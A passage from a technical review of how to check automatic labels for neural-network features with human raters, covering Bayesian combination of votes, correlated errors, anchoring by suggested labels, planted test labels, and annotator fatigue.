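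Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time in the current version of the study. An earlier version reported 13%. Even the lower rate makes most "yes" answers wrong when a concept is rare. If 10 of 1,000 images contain the concept, a rater who is wrong 13% of the time says "yes" to about 9 of those 10 and to about 129 of the other 990, so only about 6% of the "yes" answers are right.

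Bayes' rule extends this reasoning to several answers. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the concept is present before anyone answers, and let $\eta$ be the raters' error rate. After $y$ "yes" answers and $n$ "no" answers, the odds that the concept is present are

$$\frac{P(\text{present})}{P(\text{absent})} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\left(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\right)^{y-n}$$

With $\pi = 0.01$, the starting odds are 1 to 99. With $\eta = 0.13$, each "yes" multiplies them by $0.87/0.13$, or about 6.7, and each "no" divides them by the same amount. The table shows the probability that the concept is present when every answer so far is "yes".

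| Raters' error rate | One yes | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 78% | 99% |
| 13% | 6% | 31% | 75% |
| 23% | 3% | 10% | 27% |

Two raters who are wrong 5% of the time provide slightly stronger evidence than three who are wrong 13% of the time. Recruiting or training better raters can therefore help more than adding another rater.

Majority vote does not account for how rare the concept is. If two raters say "yes" and one says "no", the majority verdict is "present". Under Bayes' rule, the "no" cancels one "yes", so the probability that the concept is present is the same as after a single "yes", which is 6% at an error rate of 13%.

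The way answers are combined affects the scores. If a label is perfect for a feature that fires on 1% of images, the true correlation is 1. But if raters label every image with a 23% error rate, the measured correlation with one rater per image is only 0.13. A majority vote of three raters raises it to 0.21. Using the Bayesian probabilities instead of the votes raises it to 0.36, because three "yes" answers then count for far more than two, but this is still far below the true correlation.

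Oikarinen and colleagues set the starting probability either to 5% for every image or to SigLIP's estimate for each one. If SigLIP gives an image a 60% chance of containing the concept, one "yes" from a rater with a 23% error rate raises the chance to 83%. The same answer about an image that SigLIP puts at 1% raises it only to 3%. The exact fixed value hardly mattered, and anything from 2% to 20% worked well.

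In a simulation with 23% of answers wrong, uniform sampling with majority vote needed about 40 times as many answers as guided sampling with Bayesian combination to reach the same accuracy. Uniform sampling with Bayesian combination still needed 25 times as many. Combining answers better helps little when the sample contains hardly any examples of the concept.

### A thousand labels for $2,160

To choose the size of their main study, Oikarinen and colleagues ran a test on ten neurons, with 600 images per neuron and nine raters per image, using ImageNet's labels as the right answers. With a small budget, using more images and fewer raters per image worked better, but adding raters became worthwhile as the budget grew. At about $2 per label, 180 images with three raters each was among the best options. They expected this design to estimate the correlation with an average error of about 20%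 if SigLIP supplied the starting probabilities, and about 25% if the starting probability was fixed.

The raters had to be in the United States and have more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%. They were shown a label and 15 images, and selected the images that contained the concept. Each task took about 15 seconds and cost 6 cents including fees, or 0.4 cents per answer. Three answers on each of 180 images therefore cost $2.16 per label.

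The main study covered 100 random neurons from each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. Five automatic methods each labeled every neuron, and evaluating the resulting 1,000 neuron-label pairs cost $2,160. Uniform sampling and majority vote would have cost an estimated $90,000 or so. The table shows the average correlation for each method, using either a fixed starting probability or one from SigLIP.

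| Labeling method | ResNet-50, fixed | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ViT-B-16, fixed | ViT-B-16, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| DnD | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. It can describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, though here it could use only one. Oikarinen and colleagues think it won because it was the only method designed to fit the whole range of activations. DnD and MAIA, which use language models to write labels, did no better than simpler methods. The researchers attribute this to uneven quality and to labels that were too specific because the methods focus on highly activating images. MAIA sometimes wrote the best label, such as "Vibrant Green Elements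 in Nature", but some of its labels were uninformative, such as "Undetermined Selectivity".

The size of Linear Explanations' lead is less certain. This version of the method uses SigLIP to find its labels, and two of the columns also use SigLIP for their starting probabilities, so any bias from SigLIP in the labels could also have raised their scores. Kim and colleagues warn about this kind of self-referential loop. Repeating the analysis with estimates from SigLIP 2 gave very similar results, but a newer model from the same family may share the bias. With a fixed starting probability, the lead over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant for either classifier ($p = 0.06$ and $p = 0.43$).

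All the correlations are low. Rater mistakes explain some of this, but Linear Explanations still averaged only 0.24 for ResNet-50 and 0.30 for ViT-B-16 when SigLIP replaced the human raters. Many of the neurons are also hard to describe with one concept. For example, one ResNet-50 neuron responds to both trains and invertebrates. By contrast, a ViT-B-16 neuron that seems to fire only on mountain goats scored above 0.5. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that methods based on language models might do better on SAE features, which more often have a single meaning that the strongest examples can reveal.

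SigLIP was also accurate without the raters. In the ten-neuron test, it was as accurate alone as about 800 human answers per label combined with a fixed starting probability, or about 100 combined with SigLIP's estimates. The main study collected 540 answers per label, which with a fixed starting probability would probably have been less accurate than SigLIP alone. Combining the answers with SigLIP's estimates was better than using either alone. Oikarinen and colleagues advise using only the model below about 100 answers per label, combining the two up to about 1,000, and relying on people above that. These thresholds come from ordinary ImageNet classes, which SigLIP recognizes well. For concepts it recognizes poorly, human answers should become worthwhile at smaller numbers.

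### When raters make the same mistake

Multiplying the odds once for each answer assumes that raters make mistakes independently. But a toy dog that fools one rater will probably fool the next. If all three raters always made the same mistakes, three "yes" answers would be no more evidence than one. With an error rate of 13% and a starting probability of 1%, they would raise the probability to 6%, not the 75% that multiplying three times gives. The interface can also cause shared mistakes, for instance by showing every rater the same misleading suggestion.

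The ratings in the ten-neuron test suggest that raters tended to make mistakes on the same images. Oikarinen and colleagues measured a Fleiss's kappa of 0.395, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If every rater had independently made mistakes on 23% of images, with no image harder than another, kappa could not have exceeded 0.29. A likely explanation is that most images were easy and a few misled many raters.

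The researchers also let the error rate differ for each image-label pair. In the distribution that best fitted the ratings, about one pair in eight has an error rate above 50%, so adding raters makes a wrong majority more likely for those pairs. This more realistic model gave slightly worse results than the model with a single error rate, possibly because even nine answers are too few to estimate how hard one image is.

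A pipeline can mix images with known answers into each session to measure how often raters are wrong on the same images, and give their combined answers less weight accordingly. It can also show each rater different examples of the same feature, so that one misleading image doesn't affect everyone.

### When disagreement is information

*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes error from human label variation, meaning plausible differences that come from subjectivity or ambiguity. So far this section has treated every disagreement as error. The paper points out that active learning usually assumes one true label per item, and that this assumption often fails when people work with language.

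One neuron responds to both trains and invertebrates. If three annotators name it "trains" and two name it "insects", a majority vote discards a correct observation. It is better to record both meanings.

Bayesian combination has the same weakness, and more answers make it worse. Suppose 60% of people see a dog in an ambiguous drawing. With a starting probability of 1% and an error rate of 23%, ten answers split six to four give a 10% chance that a dog is present. A hundred answers split sixty to forty raise that chance to almost 100%. The formula cannot represent a drawing that is partly a dog. Gruber and colleagues discuss soft labels, which store a probability for each category instead of a single verdict. A soft label of 0.6 can record that 60% of people see a dog, and more answers make that figure more precise without pushing it toward 0 or 1.

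Close calls are also common when people compare features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), people chose which of two sets of images was more focused on a single concept. Three people answered each of 1,000 questions, with the majority deciding. The majority agreed with an automatic score 93.5% of the time when the two sets' scores were far apart, but only 55.7% when they were nearly equal. Majority vote still produced a winner in the close cases, so a catalog that stored only the winner would not show how arbitrary the choice was.

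Telling ambiguity from error is difficult because the reasoning can become circular. Gruber and colleagues note that people take disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective, then use the supposed subjectivity to explain the disagreement. A pipeline needs other evidence, which the proportion of "yes" answers can provide if there are enough raters. With a 23% error rate, about 77 of 100 raters should say "yes" when the concept is present and about 23 when it is absent. If 60 say "yes", the count is far from both, so the image is probably ambiguous or unusually hard. Three or five answers are too few to show this, but a pipeline could pool answers across many examples of the same feature.

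More careful raters agreed with each other more. When three of the paper's authors rated 150 images for each of the ten neurons in Oikarinen and colleagues' test, their kappa was 0.774, about twice that of the crowdworkers, so much of the crowd's disagreement there was probably error. But the researchers had chosen ImageNet classes that seemed relatively unambiguous for this test. In the main study, where the labels were sometimes vague or meaningless, the crowd's kappa was lower, at 0.274 for ResNet-50 and 0.191 for ViT-B-16, and the researchers think ambiguity caused part of the disagreement.

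Asking annotators for reasons can separate mistakes from real ambiguity more directly. Gruber and colleagues describe earlier work in which annotators explained their labels and then, in a second round, judged whether each explanation was valid. An annotator who chose "trains" by mistake would probably reject that answer on seeing it again. If two different answers are both judged valid in the second round, that suggests real ambiguity. Reasons are also useful when annotators agree, because they sometimes choose the same label for different reasons.

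When annotators disagree about a feature, software can test their answers on the network, a check that most subjective tasks don't allow. If some annotators say "trains" and others say "insects", the pipeline can collect new photographs of each and record the neuron's activity. If the neuron fires on both, both names should go into the catalog. If it fires on only one, the other name was wrong or described an accidental detail of the original examples. If the results are inconclusive, the pipeline should mark the feature as ambiguous so that a rule that selects uncertain features doesn't keep choosing it.

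## How suggested labels sway the annotator

Annotators can also agree because the interface showed them all the same label. Most loops show the automatic label from the start and ask for a yes or no. This is easy to build and gives an answer that software can use immediately, but people who have read a label tend to look for what it describes.

### Anchoring and justified trust

Anchoring happens when a suggestion seen first pulls a later judgment toward it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations countries are African. Those who saw 10 answered 25%, and those who saw 65 answered 45%, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

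An automatic label is often right, so it can be reasonable to lean on it. Suppose an annotator knows that 80% of a pipeline's labels are right, which is odds of 4 to 1. For one feature, the examples don't seem to fit the label, and taken alone they would make it three times as likely to be wrong as right. Combining this evidence with the pipeline's track record gives odds of 4 to 3, or a 57% chance that the label is right, so a rational annotator would approve it.

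The annotator's trust in the suggested label is justified, and deferring to it is fine if the goal is to settle on the best available label. It is a problem if the annotator was meant to give a second opinion, because the pipeline records an approval and treats it as new evidence for the label, even though the annotator's own reading counted against that label.

Experiments can distinguish justified trust from anchoring by planting wrong suggestions. Annotators whose trust is justified should follow a suggestion less often when the evidence against it is strong, and should be more accurate with good suggestions than without any. Anchored annotators move toward a suggestion even when it is worthless.

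### An experiment with 410 annotators

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) is the most detailed test of this kind of review. Crowdworkers labeled 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, choosing any number of 20 possible labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labeled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. In total, 410 people gave more than 7,000 annotations, including those from partial repeats with a second language model and with conversations from Boston.

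A control group saw no suggestions. Three other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4. One group saw them as a line of text below the quote, another saw the same line with a note that the suggestions came from AI, and the third saw them as highlighted options in the answer form.

Annotators who saw suggested labels took 66 to 79 seconds per quote, compared with 54 in the control group, possibly because they also had to rate the suggestions. They felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but their results on questions that tested basic understanding did not change significantly.

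The suggestions greatly affected the labels. The next table shows the percentage of a model's suggested labels that annotators also chose, by how many of the five annotators had to agree. The control column compares unaided annotators with GPT-4.

| Agreement required | Control | With GPT-4's suggestions | With Llama's suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% | 65% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% | 53% |
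| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% | 30% |

The ranges cover all three ways of presenting the suggestions, so telling people the labels came from AI made little difference. Highlighting the suggestions in the form produced the most unanimous answers.

An analyst could have drawn different conclusions from the assisted labels than from the control group's. In the control group, "basing decisions on data" was the rarest of three personal reasons for health decisions, with 4 cases. In the group that saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, it had 19 and tied for second.

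The suggestions also made GPT-4 appear much better at the task. Schroeder and colleagues measured its performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that counts both missed and false labels. Its average F1 was 0.47 with the control group's labels as the right answers, and 0.79 with the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as text. GPT-4's own labels were the same in both calculations. For Llama, the score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

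The experiment can't show how much of the shift was a mistake, because the task is subjective and people choosing among 20 labels without help may have missed some that applied.

### Why approval is weak evidence

The value of an approval depends on how often annotators approve wrong labels. Let $\pi$ be the share of labels that are right, $a$ the probability that an annotator approves a right label, and $b$ the probability that they approve a wrong one. The probability that an approved label is right is then

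$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{\pi a}{\pi a + (1-\pi)\, b}$$

If $b$ is close to $a$, the approval changes little. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured how often people approve wrong suggestions on a task with clear right answers. They asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check figures supposedly extracted by an AI from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and planted several types of error. The last column of the table is calculated assuming $\pi = 0.5$ and $a = 0.95$.

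| Planted error | Caught | Approved ($b$) | Chance that an approved suggestion is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled number | 82% | 18% | 84% |
| Number from the wrong year or category | about 77% | about 23% | 81% |
| Number that breaks the task's rules | 31% | 69% | 58% |

To reject a faulty feature label, an annotator often has to think of something that isn't on the screen. For the label "misspelled words" on feature 1013764, that could be a typo in ordinary English. In such cases, an annotator's approval would raise the chance that the label is right only from 50% to 58%.

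Asking more people doesn't solve the problem if they all see the same label. Suppose annotators answer a yes/no question correctly 70% of the time on their own, and the suggested answer is also right 70% of the time. When they see the suggestion, they copy it 60% of the time and otherwise judge for themselves. Each annotator is still right 70% of the time, since $0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.7$. But two annotators now agree 73% of the time instead of 58%, because they often copy the same answer.

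With suggested labels, the majority vote of three people falls from 78% to 73% correct, because a wrong suggestion tends to mislead several people at once. A team that judges quality by agreement among annotators would conclude that the suggestions had helped. Beck and colleagues warn that studies reporting good results from suggested labels often measure quality this way.

### Experts and trained annotators

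Schroeder and colleagues studied crowdworkers on a subjective task, but note that specialists might behave differently. There is less evidence on specialists, but suggestions clearly sway them too. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to identify topics in texts, which is similar to naming features. The experts agreed with a language model 71.5% of the time when they saw its suggestions, compared with 43.9% when they didn't. Suggestions also increased their speed from 96 to 225 words a minute. But they listed only 12 topics with suggestions, compared with 27 without, and the model had missed five topics altogether. The list may be shorter partly because the experts grouped topics more tidily, and four people are too few for precise estimates.

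Researchers who build collections of grammatically analyzed sentences have worried about this for longer. They often use pre-annotation, in which a program called a parser analyzes each sentence and a person corrects the result. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) tested pre-annotation on 360 English sentences with five students who had months of training and practice. For each sentence, one student wrote an analysis from scratch and a second corrected it. Two others each corrected the output of a different parser. The students making corrections didn't know whether a person or a program had produced the analysis.

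The first parser, Turbo, correctly linked 82.3% of words to the rest of the sentence when measured against the version that started with a person. It scored 89.2% against the corrected version of its own output. It scored 84.4% against the version that started from the other parser's output, which is still higher than 82.3%, presumably because the two parsers shared some mistakes that the students had let through.

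The fifth student, who didn't know where the versions came from, ranked them wherever they differed, and preferred the human-first version to each parser-based one in 57–64% of cases, depending on the parser and the type of label. Starting from a parser's output therefore made the finished analyses somewhat worse, and also made the parser look more accurate than it was.

Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023), in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, found no such harm. Four annotators analyzed Czech sentences, and working from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long as starting from a parser's output. Accuracy was about the same (95.0% with the parser and 94.5% without), and the annotators agreed with each other more when they used it. The parser had scored about 91% in earlier tests, compared with 82% for the parsers that Berzak and colleagues used, and anchoring does less damage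 when the suggestions are usually right. The two studies also differed in language and type of text, so parser accuracy may not fully explain the different results. A team checking feature labels doesn't know in advance whether its labels are as good as the better parser's output.

Higher agreement can also be harmless. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2025), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, asked 18 people to mark events in videos and label them as normal or abnormal. With AI suggestions, people were 23% faster on average and more consistent with each other, but the overall variety of their labels hardly changed. They think the suggestions mainly helped people place the start and end of each event, though they can't rule out subtler anchoring. If a feature responds to errors in code, it does no harm if everyone labels it "errors in code" instead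 of "programming mistakes", but it does matter if everyone gives it a wrong label such as "misspelled words".

Suggestions seem to save more time when they replace more mechanical work. Drawing a grammatical analysis or marking events in a video involves a lot of mechanical work, while ticking labels involves very little. Checking a feature is mostly reading, so a suggested label probably saves little time unless it makes the annotator read less carefully.

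None of these experiments used features of a neural network. *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making*, a 2024 review, notes that novices rely on AI too much because they lack the knowledge to spot its errors. Expertise in interpretability may likewise help annotators spot errors, but it doesn't tell them what an unfamiliar feature detects. The expert in Kim and colleagues' DECODE study also read suggestions before judging.

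### Early experience and attitudes

People's first experiences with a system may affect how much they rely on it later. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, describes an experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people who saw the system's strengths first relied on it too much and made significantly more errors. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do.

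Beck and colleagues did not find this pattern. Whether the first three of their ten suggestions were all right or all wrong made no meaningful difference to how people handled the other seven, possibly because the table with the answer was always on the screen, so people could check each suggestion afresh. Three suggestions may also be too few to leave a lasting impression. Early impressions could matter more in a feature-checking session, which is longer and has many labels that are harder to check.

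People who were skeptical of AI before the task caught more of the wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct ones. A bonus for the most accurate 10% had no meaningful effect, perhaps because it was small (75 pence) or because people were already doing their best.

### What suggestions recover

Annotators working alone miss labels that suggestions can help them catch. In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) studied short texts in 11 languages that annotators at Duolingo, a language-learning company, had labeled for clues about the speaker, such as whether the speaker is a parent or a vegetarian. Experts later relabeled a sample under clearer guidelines. When the original annotators applied a label, they were usually right (over 90% of the time for eight of the nine labels), but for most labels they found only around half of the cases.

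A language model found some of the cases the annotators had missed, including an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" The 50% figure probably exaggerates how much people miss in general, because Gao and colleagues deliberately chose many texts on which the model and the annotators disagreed, and some of the original labels counted as wrong only because the guidelines had changed. The model also made mistakes, sometimes labeling a speaker as a parent because the text mentioned someone else's mother.

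A feature's second meaning is just as easy to miss. Someone who sees four passages about trains and one about insects may dismiss the insects as noise, but would look again if the label said "trains and invertebrates". The aim is therefore to benefit from the suggestion without losing the annotator's independent judgment.

### Judging the evidence first

Evidence-first review collects both. It works as follows:

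1. The annotator reads the examples without any label on the screen.
2. They write a short name, or predict which of several new passages activate the feature.
3. The system saves this answer and then shows the automatic label.
4. The annotator keeps or changes the answer, and the system saves the second version separately.

The annotator's first answer, given before seeing the suggested label, is independent evidence about the label. The second, given after seeing it, can include anything the annotator had overlooked. Comparing the two shows how often the label changes people's minds.

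Gao and colleagues showed annotators the model's answers only after the annotators had made their own judgments. They didn't compare this order with showing the suggestions first, so its effect is unknown. Results from Schroeder and colleagues and from Berzak and colleagues show how much seeing suggestions beforehand can change people's first judgments, but neither team tested showing suggestions afterward.

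An invented example shows why the first answer could be worth the effort. Suppose half of all labels are right, and an annotator who hasn't seen them writes a matching name for 60% of the right labels and 10% of the wrong ones. A match then raises the chance that a label is right from 50% to 86%, compared with 58% for an approval in the hardest case above. A mismatch lowers it to 31%. This is weaker evidence than a match because people can overlook things or describe them badly. Some wrong labels still match because a person and a language model shown the same strong examples may both give the same wrong name, such as "misspelled words".

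The main drawback of having annotators write their own names for features is the time it takes. An extra 15 seconds per feature would add about two hours to a set of 500. Asking for predictions about new passages instead avoids having to match differently worded names. A quicker option is to hide the label for a random fifth of the features. If annotators support the labels much less often on those features than on the rest, the visible labels are probably swaying them, though the team has to allow for naming a feature being harder than approving a label.

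### Rival labels

Another option is to show several labels in random order without marking the pipeline's choice. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that alternatives might reduce the influence of a single set of suggestions, but they didn't test this.

Berzak and colleagues' results suggest where this would help. They looked at cases where a student had approved a parser's answer that differed from the human-first version. The judge preferred the human-first version 74–85% of the time when the other parser had given a different answer, but only 52–58% of the time when both parsers had given the same answer. Most of the harm therefore came from mistakes that the other parser did not share.

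A pipeline could have two different language models label each feature and show both labels when the labels clearly differ. Each extra label takes a few seconds to read, compared with about a minute for the examples. The second label has to be plausible, since annotators will learn nothing from choosing between "errors in code" and "types of cheese".

Mikulová and colleagues showed annotators an independent human analysis of each sentence's meaning and used software to check their work for combinations that the rules forbid. Together these raised accuracy from 95.0% to 96.6% for people correcting a parser's output, and from 94.5% to 96.8% for people starting from scratch, without adding much time. Someone labeling a feature could similarly look at the words that the feature makes the model more likely to produce, which are independent evidence if the explainer used only activating examples.

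### Planted wrong labels

A pipeline can also mix labels that it knows to be wrong into a session and count how many the annotator approves. This doesn't prevent anchoring, but it measures $b$ and allows a correction. If annotators approve a share $A$ of the real labels, the share that is actually right is

$$\pi = \frac{A - b}{a - b}$$

The correction is accurate only if the planted errors are as hard to notice as the real ones. Suppose annotators approve 85% of the real labels and $a$ is 0.95. If the team plants obvious errors and annotators approve 18% of them, the formula estimates that 87% of the real labels are right. But if the real errors are as hard to notice as Beck and colleagues' rule-breaking numbers, $b$ is 0.69 and only 62% are right. A team should therefore plant labels that are slightly too broad or too narrow, such as "mistakes of any kind" for feature 1013764, after checking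 that they are wrong.

The measured approval rate is also imprecise. With 50 planted labels, a rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 13 points. If one label in ten is planted, reaching 50 takes a session of 500 queries, and the annotator spends a tenth of the time on answers the team already knows. It is also unclear whether planted errors make people more careful, since starting with three wrong suggestions did not do so in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

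### Making people slow down

An interface can force a pause by hiding the approve button for a few seconds or requiring a reason for each answer. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work in which anchoring grew stronger when people had little time to decide. In their own experiment, time spent on the whole task had almost no direct correlation with accuracy. After they adjusted for other differences between people, slower people caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. Since people chose their own pace, this doesn't show what a forced pause would do.

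Extra steps can also discourage people from rejecting suggestions. Beck and colleagues required some participants to type the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion. These participants rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. But a pipeline that relies on people to find faulty labels would miss more of them. Interfaces that ask for a better label only after a rejection create the same incentive to approve. Bogani and colleagues found that about a third of people never used optional controls for changing concepts, which is another reason not to make correcting a label harder than approving it.

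Berzak and colleagues required reviewers to do something for every word, either deleting a marker beside it to approve its analysis or typing a correction after the marker. This was meant to stop people from approving answers without looking, but the anchoring effect was still clear. An interface for labeling features could prompt more thought by having annotators point to the passage that best supports the label and the one that fits it worst, whether they accept or reject it.

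Asking annotators how confident they are might help to find doubtful approvals. *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that wrong labels from a language model misled crowdworkers who were checking facts, but that the workers were less confident when they made mistakes by relying on the model. A pipeline could send low-confidence approvals to a second annotator who hasn't seen the label. The confidence scores need careful interpretation, though, because Schroeder and colleagues found that suggestions made people more confident in general.

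### Anchoring in language models

A language model used in place of the human annotator can also be swayed. Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts said the text was a revision and gave a made-up earlier score, chosen at random below 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average with these prompts, by 0.03 to 0.71 points.

GPT-4.1 was also tested on messages that people had labeled as complying or not complying with a company's rules. The model corrected 21.6% of another classifier's mistakes when the prompt contained only the message, but 11.3% when the prompt also included the classifier's wrong label. In a separate set, the model gave 167 correct answers on its own, but switched 17 of them to a wrong label when that label was planted in the prompt.

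Warning the model to ignore the earlier result prevented the loss of accuracy on the company's messages, but it did not reduce the shift in a test with numerical scores. Asking the model to reason step by step made that shift larger. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving irrelevant earlier results out of the prompt.

Newer models show a related weakness when they search for information. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), changing which document came first on a results page swayed the answers of nine out of ten models, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When the models received all the documents in full at the start, the experiment detected an order effect in only one. A scorer in an interpretability pipeline should therefore receive all the passages at once, without earlier scores. A scorer giving a second opinion on what a feature detects should also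 write its own label before it sees the first one.

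## Fatigue, practice and rare cases over a labeling session

The calculations so far used a fixed error rate for each annotator, but in a real session the rate changes. People usually improve over the first few dozen items as they learn the task, and they may get worse later as they tire. They can also start repeating one answer without much thought, or overlook wrong labels because they have seen so few. These problems can look alike in the data but need different remedies. For example, a break may help a tired annotator, but it doesn't change how rarely wrong labels appear.

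### The first 25 items

*How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou, 2018) studied 44 students at two universities who labeled tweets about a US presidential debate. Their time per tweet dropped quickly at first and leveled off after about 25 tweets.

The researchers tested whether easy tweets get more reliable labels than difficult ones, both in this early phase and after it. They trained small classifiers on each student's labels, some on easy tweets and others on difficult ones, and compared them, assuming that more reliable labels make a better classifier. The easy tweets gave the better classifier in only 13 of 54 comparisons using labels from a student's first 25 tweets, but in 36 of 54 using labels from the next 25. One explanation is that the earliest labels were so noisy that they hid the difference between easy and difficult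 tweets.

The 54 comparisons reuse the same tweets, so they are much weaker evidence than 54 separate tests. Räbiger and colleagues call the study preliminary. They ignored everything after the fiftieth tweet to avoid fatigue effects, so their results don't show when accuracy starts to fall.

Early judgments can also suffer because the annotator doesn't yet know how good or bad the items get. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), 240 crowdworkers scored the same five items, with two workers for each of the 120 possible orders. Scores for the best and worst items were closer together at the start than at the end, perhaps because people held back extreme scores in case something more extreme came later. Practice items for feature labeling should therefore include both very good and very bad labels.

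### Three students over ten weeks

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students labeling the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, their native language. After 65 training tweets, the students labeled seven batches of 500. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, with the steepest drop between the fourth and fifth batches.

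The students' average run of identical labels also grew, from 1.4–1.5 in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, though the increase was clear for only two of the three students. Those two also produced more runs of five or more from the fifth batch onward, when agreement was low. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as autopilot labeling.

Some runs occur by chance. If tweets come in random order and a share $p_c$ of them get label $c$, the average run length is

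$$\bar{L} = \frac{1}{1 - \sum_c p_c^2}$$

The finished dataset is about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, so runs of the same label would average 1.6 tweets if the labels were in random order. Actual runs were slightly shorter than that in training and slightly longer at the end. Part of the increase could come from a change in the tweets, or from a student who started to use "neutral" more often.

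Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that an average run of identical answers longer than 1.8 could trigger a discussion or a rest break. That threshold won't work for checking feature labels. If 90% of the labels are right, an attentive annotator who approves all of those and rejects the rest will have an average run of 5.6.

The best predictor of agreement was how far apart in time the students had labeled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labeled it within a minute, and 0.65 when the first and last labels were more than a day apart. But students who label the same tweet within a minute may be sitting together, and conversation could explain some of their agreement. Long gaps were also more common in later batches, which coincided with deadlines, tests and preparation for exams.

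Labeling speed was a poor warning sign of falling agreement. The typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch, but the biggest change came while agreement was still high. The students also spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on.

A study of three people can show that this kind of drift happens, but not how common it is. It also can't separate tiredness from boredom, exams or a gradual change in standards. The work took about ten weeks, so the results provide little evidence about what happens within two hours.

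### Crowdworkers who stayed accurate

A much larger study, *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016), found almost no decline. It analyzed three collections of image data that Mechanical Turk workers produced over three to nine months. The table covers workers who completed at least 100 tasks, which takes five to seven hours. The study counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority vote of other workers.

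| Task | Workers included | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe parts of an image | 657 of 2,674 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Write questions and answers | 128 of 2,179 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Check questions and answers | 177 of 3,913 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

People checking questions and answers also became about 25% faster, taking under 3.4 seconds per item instead of 4.5.

The second column shows the main limitation. Between 75% and 95% of workers did fewer than 100 tasks, and those who tired easily or did badly may have been among the first to leave. A follow-up experiment with 1,134 workers suggests they were. Hata and colleagues varied the required accuracy and rejected work from people who fell below it. Raising the requirement didn't make people more accurate. But of 267 workers who could see their own score and a required score of 96%, 200 stopped working once they fell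 below it.

These workers could also rest whenever they liked between tasks, which took three or four minutes each. The analysis measured progress as a share of each worker's total time on the job, so the averages would not show a drop in accuracy during the second hour of every sitting.

Accuracy can also stay high while effort falls. Workers' image descriptions became somewhat more repetitive over time, and about 7% of the workers relied heavily on stock phrases that fit almost any picture. Someone naming features could also fall back on names like "common words", which are usually correct but rarely useful.

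No published study appears to have measured fatigue in people labeling features. In the DECODE sessions, Kim and colleagues found that all three experts took longer per label with each successive stage, but the questions also got harder. The researchers didn't test whether the experts would give the same answers again. Even software designed to account for fatigue has relied on guesses. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) treats 50 annotations as a reasonable point for fatigue to begin. In its example, the annotator then gets 2% worse at each further threshold.

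### What breaks change

Short breaks can lead people to keep working. In *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*, Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues (2013) gave each crowdworker one of three tasks, with breaks for a comic, breaks for a small gambling game, or no breaks. Each of the nine groups had 30 workers.

Rzeszotarski and colleagues estimate from their statistical model that people rating Wikipedia articles, the task with the most reading, did about three times as many items with the game and more than four times as many with the comic. When people decided whether two database entries matched, only the comic helped. When they made rapid judgments about images, they did about half as much work with the game. The researchers suspect that switching to a very different activity has a drawback, and that a break is just a distraction when the task is quick and easy.

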